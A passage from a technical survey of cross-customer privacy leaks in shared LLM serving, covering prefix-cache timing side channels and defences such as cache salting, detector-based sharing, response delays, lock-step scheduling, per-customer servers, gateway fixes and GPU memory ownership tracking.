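| ShareGPT conversations | 7.1% | 25.5% |
| Multi-turn chat | 31.5% | 9.5% |
| Mixed single tasks | 0% | 63.1% |

In one set of tests, separate caches lengthened the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for a Llama model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3% to 38.9% for one with 70 billion.

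Addagada proposes recovering most of the loss by adding the salt later in the chain. If the first k blocks contain instructions that all accounts share, the engine hashes them without a salt and adds it at block k:

hₖ = H(σₚ ‖ hₖ₋₁, tokens of block k).

All later hashes inherit the salt, so the private part of the prompt stays separate. With a shared preamble of 2,000 tokens followed by 119 private ones, k is 125. Addagada estimates a time to first token of 41.2 ms, which keeps about 93% of the benefit of full sharing (108.4 of the 116.8 ms that a complete hit saves). With a 1,500-token preamble, 63% of that benefit remains.

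These figures are extrapolated by adding 8.4 ms, for 119 tokens at the uncached rate of 0.07 ms each, to the 32.8 ms of a full hit. In the same measurements, a cached text of 1,447 tokens took 38.7 ms, longer than the cached text of 2,119 tokens, so the measurements vary by almost as much as the added time. Nobody has yet run this design in an engine, and vLLM's `cache_salt` can only salt the first block.

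Addagada argues that the unsalted blocks reveal nothing, because every user hits them. Sun and Xiao object that an observer can still tell whether somebody has used a given template. Addagada's argument holds if every request on the server carries the same preamble, because the preamble is then always in the cache and a hit is uninformative. But if only one customer's application uses the preamble, a hit shows that the application is active and confirms the wording of its instructions, which Addagada notes may contain proprietary rules.

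### Sharing what a detector clears

Two other designs inspect the text and share what they classify as harmless. SafeKV, by Chu and colleagues, stores every new block as private, reusable only by the account that created it. A detector then checks the text in the background. Fixed rules search for patterns such as phone numbers, and a language model with one billion parameters looks for what the rules miss. The served model classifies the uncertain cases, which are fewer than 8% of requests. If the detector finds nothing sensitive, SafeKV lets all users reuse the block.

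SafeKV can avoid much of the slowdown caused by separate caches. In conversations with long repeated histories, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model took 50% longer to produce its first token with separate caches than with full sharing, and 12% longer with SafeKV. For DeepSeek-R1, the increases were 118% and 34%. SafeKV's throughput was 1.36 to 2.66 times that of separate caches.

The detector can miss sensitive text that contains no obvious identifier. Pennas and colleagues rebuilt SafeKV, whose code is not public, and found that it overlooked secrets in about 3% of prompts. One example was "I pick up insulin weekly".

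SafeKV also monitors who reuses each block and makes the block private again if the pattern suggests probing. Sun and Xiao point out that this is too late when an attacker can learn the answer from one request. They did not test SafeKV, but argue that any block it allows users to share stays as detectable as in an unprotected cache.

*CachePrune* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shares text in smaller pieces. An ordinary prefix cache can't skip a name in the middle of a prompt, because every later block depends on it. CachePrune cuts the prompt at the sensitive tokens and reuses any remaining piece of at least 128 tokens wherever it reappears. Since keys and values depend on the preceding text, CachePrune recomputes the quarter of the tokens in each piece that depended most on text outside the piece.

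| Dataset | Time to first token, no sharing | With CachePrune | Answer score, no sharing | With CachePrune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 797 ms | 273 ms | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Stories and film scripts | 1,675 ms | 705 ms | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Meeting transcripts | 1,554 ms | 342 ms | 0.24 | 0.24 |

CachePrune's largest gain is a factor of 4.5, but the comparison favours it. The baseline reuses nothing, not even text the same account has just sent, so the gain over giving each account its own salt would be smaller. Wu and colleagues also filled the cache beforehand with a lightly altered copy of each prompt.

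In tests of CachePrune, an observer could not recover any token that the detector had marked. Guessing the missing words from the surrounding text recovered 2.2% of them exactly and 6.4% in meaning. The tests covered only which pieces were reusable. The reused values come from a forward pass over another user's prompt, including the text before the piece, and CachePrune recomputes only some of them. One user's answer can therefore depend slightly on what another user wrote, which cannot happen with a prefix cache.

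CachePrune's strictest setting treats everything the user typed as sensitive and shares only fixed instructions and retrieved documents. Sun and Xiao argue that the choice of document can still reveal the question. They tested a question-answering system that used 48 Wikipedia articles and an ordinary shared cache. An observer who knew when the victim asked a question picked the retrieved passage out of four candidates in 97% of cases on an idle server and 85% at half load, compared with 25% expected by chance.

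### Restricting reuse after the first hit

CacheSolidarity, by Pennas and colleagues, records which account created each cache block and gives each block a flag, instead of classifying the text. Suppose three customers send the same instructions followed by their own names. The first customer's request creates the blocks. The second customer's request reuses the instruction blocks, and because it comes from another account, the system flags the last shared block. Other accounts can then reuse blocks up to the flag but not what the first customer wrote after it, so the third customer can't use a cache hit to test for the first customer's name.

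This design gave up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than separate caches, and it added 0.007 ms per request. Pennas and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't protect a secret in the first block of a prompt, or one that an observer guesses correctly on the first try. In four collections of prompts, they found secrets in the first block of at most 1.35% of prompts, and a language model guessed the secret on its first try in 1.5% to 5% of cases.

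Sun and Xiao ran the published code and detected the first hit across accounts with an advantage of 0.979 to 0.983. The flags were a new source of information because their position depends on what earlier users sent. Sun and Xiao could read that position with an advantage of 0.973 to 0.981.

These results are compatible with the low percentages that Pennas and colleagues report, because the two groups considered different attackers. A stranger who has to guess a name will usually be wrong the first time, while the rival who already has a copy of the law firm's contract will always be right on the first attempt.

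CacheSolidarity can also switch off its protection when the server is so busy that hits and misses take about equally long. This saves some recomputation, but the decision is based on the response time of the request that hits the cache. Sun and Xiao's results at half load show that other requests can reveal a hit when that response time no longer does.

### Whether to share at all

The argument for sharing the cache is that most prompt text is not private. In a set of search questions that Wu and colleagues examined, the user's own words made up 8.8% of the prompt, and a standard detector marked 2.3% of those words as sensitive. Separate caches therefore give up all reuse between accounts to protect 0.2% of the prompt. Pennas and colleagues add that separation slows down every honest customer, including those not under attack.

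Addagada offers a formal version of this argument. In a game-theoretic model, caches isolated by session become the stable choice only once more than 31.6% of users are adversaries. The threshold comes from four assumed payoffs:

(0.45 − 0.15) / ((0.70 − 0.05) + (0.45 − 0.15)) = 0.30 / 0.95.

The first two are the benefits of shared and isolated caching, and the other two are the losses to an adversary under each. The result only weakly supports sharing, because Addagada did not measure these values and a single observer can seriously harm one victim while the average user still gains.

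The argument for separating the cache is that a detector can classify the words in a prompt but can't judge what sending them reveals about the user. A public document about a rare disease contains nothing private, but the fact that an account has just loaded it may be private. Pennas and colleagues themselves write that full isolation is the only reliable approach if a service needs absolute security. Sun and Xiao prove that any speed-up one account can observe from another's text also reveals information about that text, so delaying responses can't both hide cache hits and preserve the speed-up for users.

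A provider that serves unrelated companies has good reason to separate the whole cache by account, because those customers rarely share long texts and most reuse happens within each account. The case for sharing is stronger in a single application whose operator writes one long preamble for all its users. The preamble's blocks stay in the cache permanently, so hits on them reveal nothing about any individual, and a salt after the preamble protects the rest. Sun and Xiao recommend that providers make any further sharing an explicit option and state what it discloses.

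## Hiding the timing of cache hits

A provider that shares one prefix cache among all its customers can try to disguise cache hits by delaying responses. The methods range from delaying only the requests that hit the cache to running the whole server on a schedule that hits don't affect. All of them are limited by the fact that a faster answer reveals the hit. A complete disguise is possible in principle, but users then wait at least as long as they would with separate caches, and only the provider benefits from the sharing.

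### Where the saved time goes

While requests are waiting, a serving engine starts each step as soon as the last one ends, so skipping work for one request lets every request queued behind it start sooner. Suppose a 2,048-token prompt reaches an idle server, and ten more requests arrive while the GPU is working on it. Processing the whole prompt takes 156 ms. If another user's request has left the first 1,024 tokens in the cache, processing takes about 87 ms, and each of the ten waiting requests starts and finishes 69 ms sooner.

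This is why a 1,024-token hit brought 16 waiting requests forward by 68 to 69 ms in Sun and Xiao's tests on vLLM. On SGLang, hits of 256 to 4,096 tokens brought waiting requests forward by 9 to 389 ms. Answers already in progress also sped up.

A very small hit can also have a large effect, because a request that just fails to fit into one step has to finish in the next. In one test, a hit of a single 16-token block brought seven of eight waiting requests forward by a full step, 156 to 162 ms. The time to first token of the request that hit the cache barely changed. As a signal of the hit, that time gave an advantage of 0.07, compared with 0.987 for the timing of the waiting requests.

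Heavy traffic can make cache hits harder to detect by timing, but it offers less protection than it seems to. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) compared response times for cached and uncached prompts on a vLLM server with real users. With only the server's ordinary traffic, an uncached request took longer than a cached one in 65% of random pairs, where 50% would be chance. Adding artificial traffic that overlapped about 61% of the measurements reduced this to 53%. Abu Bakar cautions that this doesn't make load a defence, and the measurements covered only the response to the request that hit the cache.

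Sun and Xiao could still detect a cache hit from the requests waiting behind it when the server ran at up to half its capacity, with an advantage of at least 0.98 even for texts of 256 tokens. Queueing delays affect neighbouring requests almost equally, so they largely cancel out when an observer compares the responses. At three quarters of capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, mainly because the server had sometimes already evicted the text.

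A high advantage doesn't make every positive result reliable. In 782 trials where the text was absent from the cache, the observer wrongly concluded once that it was present. The true rate of false alarms could be as high as 0.61%. If only one in 1,000 candidate texts is really in the cache, a positive result might therefore be right only 14% of the time. If one in 100 is, it is right at least 62% of the time. The channel works best for someone who already has good reason to suspect that a particular text is in the cache, such as the rival with a copy of the law firm's contract.

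### Delaying only the hit

The simplest way to hide a cache hit is to delay the response until it takes as long as a miss. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) suggested this in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, after testing 17 commercial services in September and October 2024. They detected caching at eight services, and seven of those shared at least one cache among all customers. At least five providers changed their systems or documentation after the researchers notified them. The researchers mainly recommended separate caches, and noted that delaying hits deprives users of faster responses but still saves the provider GPU time.

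The waiting requests reveal that saved GPU time. Sun and Xiao assumed a perfect version of the defence, in which the response to a hit is indistinguishable from the response to a miss, and left the scheduler unchanged. Other requests still revealed the hit with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang.

Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, built a defence that delays responses only when a user's behaviour looks like probing. For every text that the operator marks as sensitive, it tracks how many different continuations each user has sent. Each new continuation adds 1 to that user's score, which shrinks by 0.5% per second:

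new score = old score × 0.995ᵗ + 1,

where t is the number of seconds since the last request. Delays begin when the score exceeds 1. The first continuation therefore goes through at full speed, and a second one straight afterwards raises the score to 2 and triggers the delay. The score needs about 138 seconds without further requests to fall back to 1.

Once the delay is active, the gateway in front of the server uses the prompt's length and recent misses to estimate the range of times a miss would take. It aims for a time near the slow end of that range and adds a 20% margin. It delays every token of the answer by the same amount, because if it delayed only the first token, the rest would arrive in a burst that would reveal the delay.

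In tests with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the first token took 150 ms on a first visit and 418 ms once Mirage's delay was active. The GPU never has to recompute a shared text, so a server with Mirage can handle more traffic than one with separate caches. At 24 requests per second, it completed about 1.6 times as many requests. When 64 users shared one sensitive text and the server was close to its limit, the first token took 611 ms with Mirage and 1,858 ms with separate caches.

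The remaining leak seems small if an observer looks only at the delayed responses. A classifier trained on 20 measurements per text scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Yan and Zhang convert this score to an advantage of about 0.06. But classifiers that also used the gaps between tokens scored up to 0.63 on a 14-billion-parameter model, an advantage of 0.26 by the same conversion.

Two larger gaps remain. First, Mirage doesn't delay the first request because one guess is unlikely to recover an unknown secret, but the rival who already has the contract needs only one guess. An operator can close this gap by delaying every access to a sensitive text, but then ordinary first visits also take 417 ms. Second, Mirage gives the GPU time saved by a hit to other requests. Yan and Zhang hide the order in which responses about the same sensitive text return, but they don't test whether unrelated requests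 behind a hit finish sooner. Sun and Xiao's results suggest that those requests would.

### Random delays

Adding a random delay to every response also hides the effect of cache hits on waiting requests, if the delays are large enough. Addagada tested Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 ms in a simulation where hits take 5 ms and misses take 50 ms. The noise cut the success rate of one timing attack from 100% to below 1%. Sun and Xiao added the same noise to response times recorded on a real server. For hits of 1,024 tokens or more, an attacker timing the waiting requests still had an advantage of 0.986 to 0.989. The advantage fell to 0.67 only for a 256-token hit, which shifted the timing of those requests by about 10 ms.

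The noise has to be much larger than the time saved, because an observer can compare several responses at once. Suppose the hit has moved k responses forward by a shift s, and the observer compares them with k responses that it couldn't have moved. The server delays each response independently by a random time from an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and long ones rare. If the average delay is μ, the earliest response in each group has an average delay of only μ/k. Comparing the earliest responses gives the observer an advantage of at least

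1 − exp(−k·s / (2μ)).

To keep the advantage at or below an allowed value e, the average delay therefore has to satisfy

μ ≥ k·s / (2·ln(1/(1 − e))).

With k = 8 and e = 0.1, the right-hand side is 8s / (2 × 0.105), or about 38 shifts. A 1,024-token hit has a shift of 69 ms, so the server has to delay every response by an average of 2.6 seconds. The delay grows quickly as the allowed advantage shrinks:

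| Allowed advantage | Average delay in shifts | Average delay for a 69 ms shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 0.4 s |
| 0.1 | 38 | 2.6 s |
| 0.01 | 398 | 27 s |

An observer who averages the responses is easier to stop than one who compares the earliest ones. In Sun and Xiao's tests, delays of 9 to 16 times the shift were enough to reduce the averaging observer's advantage to 0.1. But a provider can't choose which comparison an observer makes, so the relevant figure is the larger delay needed when the observer compares the earliest responses.

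Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of about eight shifts for the same k and e, or 0.55 seconds, more than 27 times the 20 ms in the simulation. A server can't send a response before it is ready, so it would have to add a constant delay to keep the total delay from going below zero. If that constant were two standard deviations, every user would wait 1.1 seconds longer on average.

Delaying responses to hide cache hits uses no extra GPU time, but it defeats the purpose of the cache. A hit of 4,096 tokens saves about 0.3 seconds, and the delay needed to hide even a 1,024-token hit is almost nine times as long. Users would get their answers much sooner if the provider gave each account its own cache.

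Rounding response times doesn't solve the problem. If the server sends responses only at multiples of 100 ms, a response that is ready after 305 ms goes out at 400 ms. If a cache hit makes it ready 69 ms earlier, after 236 ms, it goes out at 300 ms, so rounding increases the difference from 69 ms to 100 ms. Turning off streaming, which *InputSnatch* (2024) lists as a possible defence, also fails, because a one-token answer arrives at practically the same time with or without streaming.

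### Fixed schedules

A server can decide in advance when to send each response, instead of blurring response times. *Predictive mitigation*, which researchers developed around 2010 for other kinds of shared systems, calculates a release time from information that doesn't depend on secrets, such as the length of a request. The server holds a response that is ready early until its release time. A late response counts as a misprediction, and the server then switches to a slower schedule to keep later mispredictions rare.

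An observer can learn something only when a misprediction occurs. The advantage is therefore at most

P(misprediction with the text in the cache) + P(misprediction without it).

For example, probabilities of 3% and 4% would limit the advantage to 0.07.

Sun and Xiao tested this method on their recorded response times, using a predictor that already knew which requests the observer would send and was therefore more accurate than a provider could expect in practice. On an idle server, the most cautious setting limited the advantage to 0.074 for 1,024-token texts and 0.028 for 4,096-token texts. Responses came 10 to 12 ms later on average than with separate caches.

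Results were worse when the cache hit decided whether a request fitted into a step. The limits were 0.17 for a 16-token hit and 0.32 for a 256-token hit, and responses were 167 and 298 ms later, respectively, than with separate caches. With other users' traffic on the server, only two of eight combinations lowered the limit to 0.1, and those responses were more than half a second late. The schedule has to allow for slow responses caused by ordinary traffic, so it makes fast ones wait a long time.

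### Why any benefit is also a signal

All these defences try to hide hits from an attacker while keeping some benefit for honest users. Sun and Xiao prove that a provider can do this only to the extent that it tolerates a leak. A user can benefit from shared text only through something they observe, such as a faster response or a smaller bill, and an attacker in the same position would observe it too.

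The proof considers one user and a text that k other accounts have sent. It replaces the text in those accounts' requests with fresh random text, one account at a time. If no observer can detect a single replacement with an advantage greater than e, each replacement changes the probability of anything the user observes by at most e. After k replacements, the change is at most k·e, and the user no longer shares the text with anyone. If response times range from 0 to R seconds, sharing the text can therefore have saved the user at most

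R·k·e

seconds on average.

Suppose R is 10 seconds and only one other account has sent the text. With e = 0.001, the user can save at most 10 ms on average. The user can save the full 0.3 seconds of a 4,096-token hit only if e is at least 0.03. At e = 0, the user saves no time, and any remaining benefit goes to the provider.

The formula sets an upper limit on the saving, and the real leak is usually far larger than the formula requires. Sun and Xiao's unprotected server gave an attacker an advantage close to 1 for the same 0.3 seconds. The limit is also loose when many accounts have sent the text. With k = 1,000 and e = 0.001, k·e is 1, so the formula no longer restricts the saving. This fits a preamble that every request on a server carries, which users can share without learning about anyone in particular.

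The provider can't avoid the limit by checking identities, because the proof treats the user who benefits as the observer. But the proof assumes that this user stays within the same rate limits as an attacker. Whether a provider could safely give the saving only to customers with much higher rate limits is an open question.

### Running in lock step with a simulated scheduler

A provider can hide hits completely if it accepts that users get no benefit. Sun and Xiao describe how, using an idea from earlier work on isolating programs. The server runs a simulated copy of its own scheduler alongside the real one:

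1. The simulated scheduler receives the same requests but treats every hit on another account's text as a miss. It decides which requests belong in each step and gives the step a fixed duration based on their number and lengths. Hits on an account's own text count as usual.
2. The real engine runs the same batch but skips whatever it can take from other accounts' cached text.
3. The engine then waits until the simulated step ends. It releases answers, rejections, usage figures and bills at the times set by the simulation.

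For the same 2,048-token prompt, the simulated step lasts 156 ms plus a safety margin, whether or not half the prompt is in the cache. With a hit, the real engine finishes after about 87 ms and the GPU stays idle for the rest of the step. Requests queued behind it start at the same time as they would have without the hit.

The proof is by induction on the simulated scheduler's steps. The scheduler uses the lengths and arrival times of requests but never checks whether one account's text matches another's, so its first step is the same with or without the cache hit. Users therefore get the same responses at the same times and send their next requests at the same times, which makes the next step the same too. The real engine never does more work than the simulated one, so it never falls behind, and the attacker's advantage is exactly 0.

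This result depends on several premises:

- There is only one server instance. Sun and Xiao haven't proved the result for several.
- Every real step ends within its fixed duration.
- A request's answer doesn't depend on its companions, which requires batch-invariant kernels. A hit changes how many tokens the GPU processes, so ordinary kernels could round differently.
- The server releases responses at exactly the planned times and also handles errors on the simulated schedule.
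- Other users may time their later requests according to when answers arrive, but not according to what the answers contain.

The timing assumptions are hard to meet. Sun and Xiao ran the matrix multiplications of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a GPU and released the results at deadlines taken from a table of measured durations. An attacker's advantage in detecting a cache hit was 0.98 with no safety margin and 0.55 with a 2% margin. The hit was detectable because a GPU runs faster after a pause, so the steps that followed a hit missed their deadlines less often. With a 5% margin, the hit was undetectable, and each step took 2.3% longer than it did without pauses.

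A second run did not confirm that a 5% margin is enough. It had no late releases, yet margins of 3%, 5% and 7% left an advantage of 0.19 to 0.57, while 4% left none. The remaining signal came from the release timer, whose overshoot varied by about 10 microseconds depending on how long the GPU had been idle. The two runs also measured step durations differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. A provider would need to test the margin on its own hardware and couldn't assume that a larger one is safer.

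### What the padding costs

The provider needs a safety margin because it knows only a range for how long the skipped work would have taken. The server has to add this margin to every step in which a hit could have occurred, because adding it only when a hit occurs would reveal the hit. Sun and Xiao prove that this extra time is unavoidable on a server whose steps are always full, if the server hides hits perfectly and does so only by pausing work or holding back results.

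If the provider knows the duration of a full step to within 0.77%, the uncertainty is about 1.2 ms per 156 ms step. A 1,024-token hit saves 68 ms once, and pausing for about 1.2 ms in every step cancels that saving after 57 steps, or about nine seconds. With other estimates of the uncertainty, this break-even time ranges from 0.4 to 50 seconds for a 1,024-token hit and from 2 to 230 seconds for a 4,096-token hit. More hits make the pauses more worthwhile for the provider, but the pauses continue even when there are no hits.

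The engine could avoid this uncertainty by replacing the skipped work with other work of exactly the same shape. That usually means processing the cached text again, as a server with separate caches already does. A server with a limited set of recurring batch shapes might measure their durations precisely and reduce the overhead.

In return, the provider gets idle GPU time. It can save energy during this time, but only if it fixes the GPU's clock speed so that pauses don't make later steps faster. It can also run its own jobs, as long as they never delay a response. It can't use the time to serve customers sooner, and it can't give them the memory that sharing frees up, because they could notice that their own cached text stays available longer. Lock-step execution therefore suits a provider that cares more about saving electricity than adding capacity. For most others, a separate cache for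 each account gives users the same privacy without a simulated scheduler or special timers.

### Where the results apply

The proofs assume that the duration of a step depends on the number and lengths of its requests but not on their content. This holds for dense models, which have no experts, but not always for mixture-of-experts models. The leak also occurs in mixture-of-experts models. In Sun and Xiao's tests with DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the advantage was 0.948 to 1.000 at up to half capacity.

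Most measurements used a single server instance. With two instances behind a router that sends requests to the one with the matching cache, the advantage for a 1,024-token text fell to 0.87 or 0.88. With four instances it was between 0.60 and 0.71. If the router ignored the cache and sent requests to each instance in turn, the advantage from a single request was much lower, 0.45 on two instances and at most 0.11 on four. Routing in turn also means that honest users find their text in the cache less often, so the provider loses part of the saving from caching.

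GPUs with more memory also have larger default token budgets, which can make short texts harder to detect. With a budget of 8,192 tokens per step on an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, the advantage for a 1,024-token text was at most 0.45. Sun and Xiao did not test any commercial services, whose batch sizes and routing rules are mostly unknown.

The observer in these tests checks whether a complete, known text is in the cache. The results don't show that anyone could use waiting requests to reconstruct an unknown prompt piece by piece on a busy server. They still matter for defences against reconstruction. If a server looks up text only through its prefix cache, and nobody can confirm any single piece of a text with an advantage above e, then replacing one candidate text with another that differs in d pieces changes what an observer sees by at most 2·d·e.

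Newer model designs can add timing differences that these defences weren't built to hide. Some models combine ordinary attention with *linear attention*, which compresses earlier tokens into a summary of fixed size. When vLLM processes a prompt for such a model, it may stop where another account's cached text ends and save the summary at that point. In tests with Qwen3.5-9B, this stop added 11 to 25 ms to a request that hit nothing in the cache. Delaying hits would not hide the added time, because the request has no hit to delay.

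## Separate instances, ownership tracking and confidential hardware

A provider that can't hide the timing of shared work can give each customer a separate server. This closes the routes between customers inside the server, but a customer with little traffic may then need six times as much machine time per token. Ownership tracking keeps the shared server and adds a small trusted program that records which user owns each piece of GPU memory. This lowers throughput by about 4 to 5%. Confidential hardware is meant to stop the provider from reading the data, which neither of the other defences does. It lowers throughput by 1 to 3% in a carefully tuned system and by up to 40% in an untuned one.

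### One server per customer

The simplest form of separation is to run one process per customer on the same GPU. Each process loads its own copy of the model. An eight-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights takes 16 GB, so four copies take 64 GB of an 80 GB Nvidia H100, before counting KV caches. The processes also compete for the same processing units, so each customer's response times still reveal how busy the others are.

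Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a GPU into partitions with their own processing units and memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's confidential computing, cites a 2023 study that found flaws in this isolation. Giving each customer a separate machine provides the strongest isolation. Except for what a shared network or router reveals, it hides even the amount of other customers' traffic, which Sun and Xiao's definition leaves visible.

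All of these arrangements make batches smaller. Suppose a decode step with B requests takes

t(B) = a + b·B,

where a is the time the step takes however many requests it serves, and b is the extra time per request. The server produces B / (a + b·B) tokens per unit of time, so each token uses a/B + b of machine time. A large batch spreads a over many tokens.

Most of *a* comes from fetching the model's weights, but small batches have other fixed overhead too. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (Pandey, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that, on an H100, an estimate of decode step time based only on arithmetic and memory speed was off by 35 to 47%. Launching many small kernels and running the CPU program between steps accounted for much of the difference.

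*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) includes a throughput curve from which a and b can be estimated. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. Setting a to 7.5 ms and b to 0.11 ms roughly reproduces their results with confidential mode off. Both values include the time spent reading prompts.

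| Requests in progress | Step time in the model | Tokens per second in the model | Tokens per second measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 ms | 131 | 173 |
| 8 | 8.4 ms | 955 | 892 |
| 16 | 9.3 ms | 1,728 | 1,703 |
| 32 | 11.0 ms | 2,904 | 2,572 |
| 64 | 14.5 ms | 4,402 | 4,170 |
| 128 | 21.6 ms | 5,931 | 6,042 |

Suppose a law firm keeps eight requests in progress and shares a server with 15 similar customers. The server handles 128 requests at once and produces 5,931 tokens per second. On its own server with the same hardware, the firm would get 955 tokens per second, so each token would take 6.2 times as much machine time, or 6.8 times based on the measured figures. If the firm works eight hours a day and other customers would have filled the shared server for the remaining 16, the factor rises to about 19.

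The firm does get faster answers, with a token every 8.4 ms instead of every 21.6 ms. A bigger customer also loses much less by having its own server. According to the model, a server with 33 requests in progress reaches half the throughput it has with 128, and one with 97 reaches 90%. A customer that can fill a server alone loses almost nothing.

Step time is only approximately linear in batch size. In *SLIM* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2026), throughput rises almost in proportion to the batch at first, then levels off because each request must also read its own KV cache from memory. Throughput levels off at smaller batches when conversations are long, so a customer who sends long documents may lose less from separation than the table suggests.

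A dedicated server separates accounts but not the users within an account, so a reseller's end users who share one account still need separate caches and operations that don't mix their data.

### Faults in the server's code

Even when a model keeps each user's numbers separate, the program running it can give one user's data to another. The ChatGPT fault of March 2023 arose outside the model. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces it to redis-py, an open-source library that ChatGPT's web server used to fetch user information from a cache. The library reused a pool of connections for different requests. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request on that connection could receive it.

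This usually caused an error. But sometimes the leftover reply had the type of data that the next request expected, and the server showed it to the wrong person. A change to the server on March 20 sharply increased the number of cancelled requests. Besides chat titles, the fault may have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. These included the last four digits of card numbers but not the full numbers.

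Giving each customer a separate model server would not have prevented this, because the fault was in the shared web application. After fixing the library, OpenAI added checks that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it.

*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) found a missing check of the same kind in llama.cpp, a popular engine that people run on their own computers. The engine can save the state of a conversation and restore it later. If the operator had enabled this feature, one client could restore a conversation saved by another client with a different valid key. This worked in all 200 trials. The server checked that a key was valid but not that the saved state belonged to the key's holder.

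After the restoration, the models repeated the other client's secret in 126 of 200 trials. Gemma and Qwen revealed it every time, and Phi-4 revealed it once in 50 trials. Relying on a model to withhold the secret is poor protection, because the second client already controls the conversation.

Ibrahim and colleagues also searched the server's memory after 12 users had sent prompts one after another, and recovered text from 11 of them. The program had copied each prompt several times and released the copies without erasing them. A patch that overwrote some of these copies reduced the recovered text from 10.8 MB to 3.4 MB, but text from 11 users remained. Erasing the KV cache changed response times by less than 0.6%, so the difficulty is finding every copy. No text remained in the program's memory regions after it exited.

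Reading this memory requires a program running under the same account on the same machine, so an ordinary customer on the network can't do it. But if a second fault lets an attacker run code on the server, the attacker can read earlier users' prompts as well as current ones. Giving each customer's session its own process, which ends with the session, would limit the damage.

### Gateways in front of the model

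Many organisations put a *gateway* between their users and the models. It checks keys, enforces limits and sends each request to one of several *backends*, the servers or outside services that run the models. If a backend fails, the gateway stops using it for a few seconds, which is called a cooldown.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooldown Landmines*, found that LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, shared these cooldowns among all customers, so one customer's failures could shut others out of working backends. In one test, a customer used up a backend's request limit and then stopped. Three, six and nine seconds later, the backends answered direct requests, but the gateway still refused another customer. The gateway also recorded backend failures for some requests that it had rejected itself without forwarding.

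No text passes from one customer to another here, but answers can change. A refused request may go to a fallback model in another region, which can break a customer's rules about where its data may be processed. In another test, five requests voted on multiple-choice questions, and one of them always chose A. When that request's failures stopped the other four from voting, all eight decisions that would have gone against A changed to A.

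Gao and colleagues built two fixes. The gateway no longer counts its own rejections as backend failures, and it applies rate-limit cooldowns only to the customer who triggered them. Genuine backend faults still affect everyone. With separate cooldowns, the number of requests sent to a fallback after the backends had recovered fell from 54 of 60 to none.

However, each customer then has to discover a real shortage separately. With 64 customers and an exhausted shared limit, requests to the backends rose from 15 to 209. When nothing failed, the median response time for 16 customers rose from 19 to 25 ms. A private model server behind a shared gateway still depends on such records, so an operator who separates customers has to separate them at the gateway too.

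### Tracking who owns each piece of GPU memory

Shi and colleagues assume that serving software will always have faults, and try to limit what a fault can expose. Their system, GIFT, relies on the fact that the CPU program that schedules requests decides where data goes but rarely needs to read it. The scheduler therefore handles only encrypted text. A separate program of 5,600 lines, the *monitor*, holds the keys and is the only one allowed to use the GPU. A request passes through the system as follows:

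1. When the server starts, the monitor loads the model's weights and registers every kernel that the model needs. It will refuse to run any other kernel.
2. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts each with the user's own key. It adds a random number to each token first, so that repeated words don't produce repeated ciphertexts.
3. The serving software, such as vLLM, queues and batches the encrypted tokens. To run a kernel, it sends the monitor a request that states who owns each input.
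4. The monitor decrypts the tokens, copies them to the GPU and records the owner of each region of memory. If the serving software has named the wrong owner, the decryption fails.
5. Before running each kernel, the monitor works out who will own the results. It refuses to run the kernel if that would mix two users' data.
6. The monitor encrypts each new token with its owner's key and returns it to the serving software, which passes it on.

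Recording an owner for every number would be far too slow. Earlier software that tracked data inside GPU programs made them 2.5 to 5.7 times slower. A user's data sits together in memory, for example in one row of a matrix or one block of the KV cache, so Shi and colleagues keep a single record for each such segment.

They also analyse each kernel in advance to find out which inputs can affect which outputs. For a kernel that adds the same set of weights to every row of a matrix, where each row belongs to one request, the rule is that each output row belongs to the owner of the matching input row. For 48 requests with 4,096 activations each, the monitor performs 97 short operations, whereas tracking every instruction for every number would take about 1.4 million.

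The monitor does this on the CPU while the GPU is still working on earlier kernels, so the GPU seldom waits. The monitor also prevents concurrent kernels from reading a region while another user's data is overwriting it.

GIFT would have stopped the fault that gave Bob a greeting meant for Alice. In that test, the tampered server pointed Bob's attention kernel at Alice's KV cache. The rule for that kernel requires all user data used to compute one result to have the same owner, so the monitor would have blocked the kernel from running. The same rule should also block a quantisation scale computed from several users' activations, and it prevents one user's request from reusing another's cached prefix.

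A person still has to write the rule for each kernel, and a program then checks the rule against the kernel's code. Shi and colleagues wrote rules for 29 families of kernels, which cover common models. If a kernel's code is secret, the operator has to infer the rule from the kernel's behaviour and may miss something. Checking a model's graph before deployment, as Küchler and colleagues do, doesn't protect against a server that an attacker has taken over.

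### What ownership tracking costs and leaves out

On Nvidia A800 GPUs, GIFT lowered the throughput of vLLM by up to 4.1% and that of DistServe, another serving system, by up to 2.3%. The highest request rate that met a fixed latency target fell by up to 5%. The monitor used at most 1.24 additional CPU cores and 130 MB of memory. The overhead is this low partly because the monitor keeps its own copy of the tables that locate KV cache blocks, which alone raised throughput by 50% compared with reading the tables from the GPU.

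A second version, GIFT-CC, runs the monitor inside confidential hardware so the machine's operator can't read its memory. Its highest request rate was up to 7% below an ordinary server's. With speculative decoding, throughput fell by up to 10.7%, mostly because confidential mode slows communication between CPU and GPU. In the same test, adding GIFT-CC to a server already in confidential mode reduced throughput by only 2.1%.

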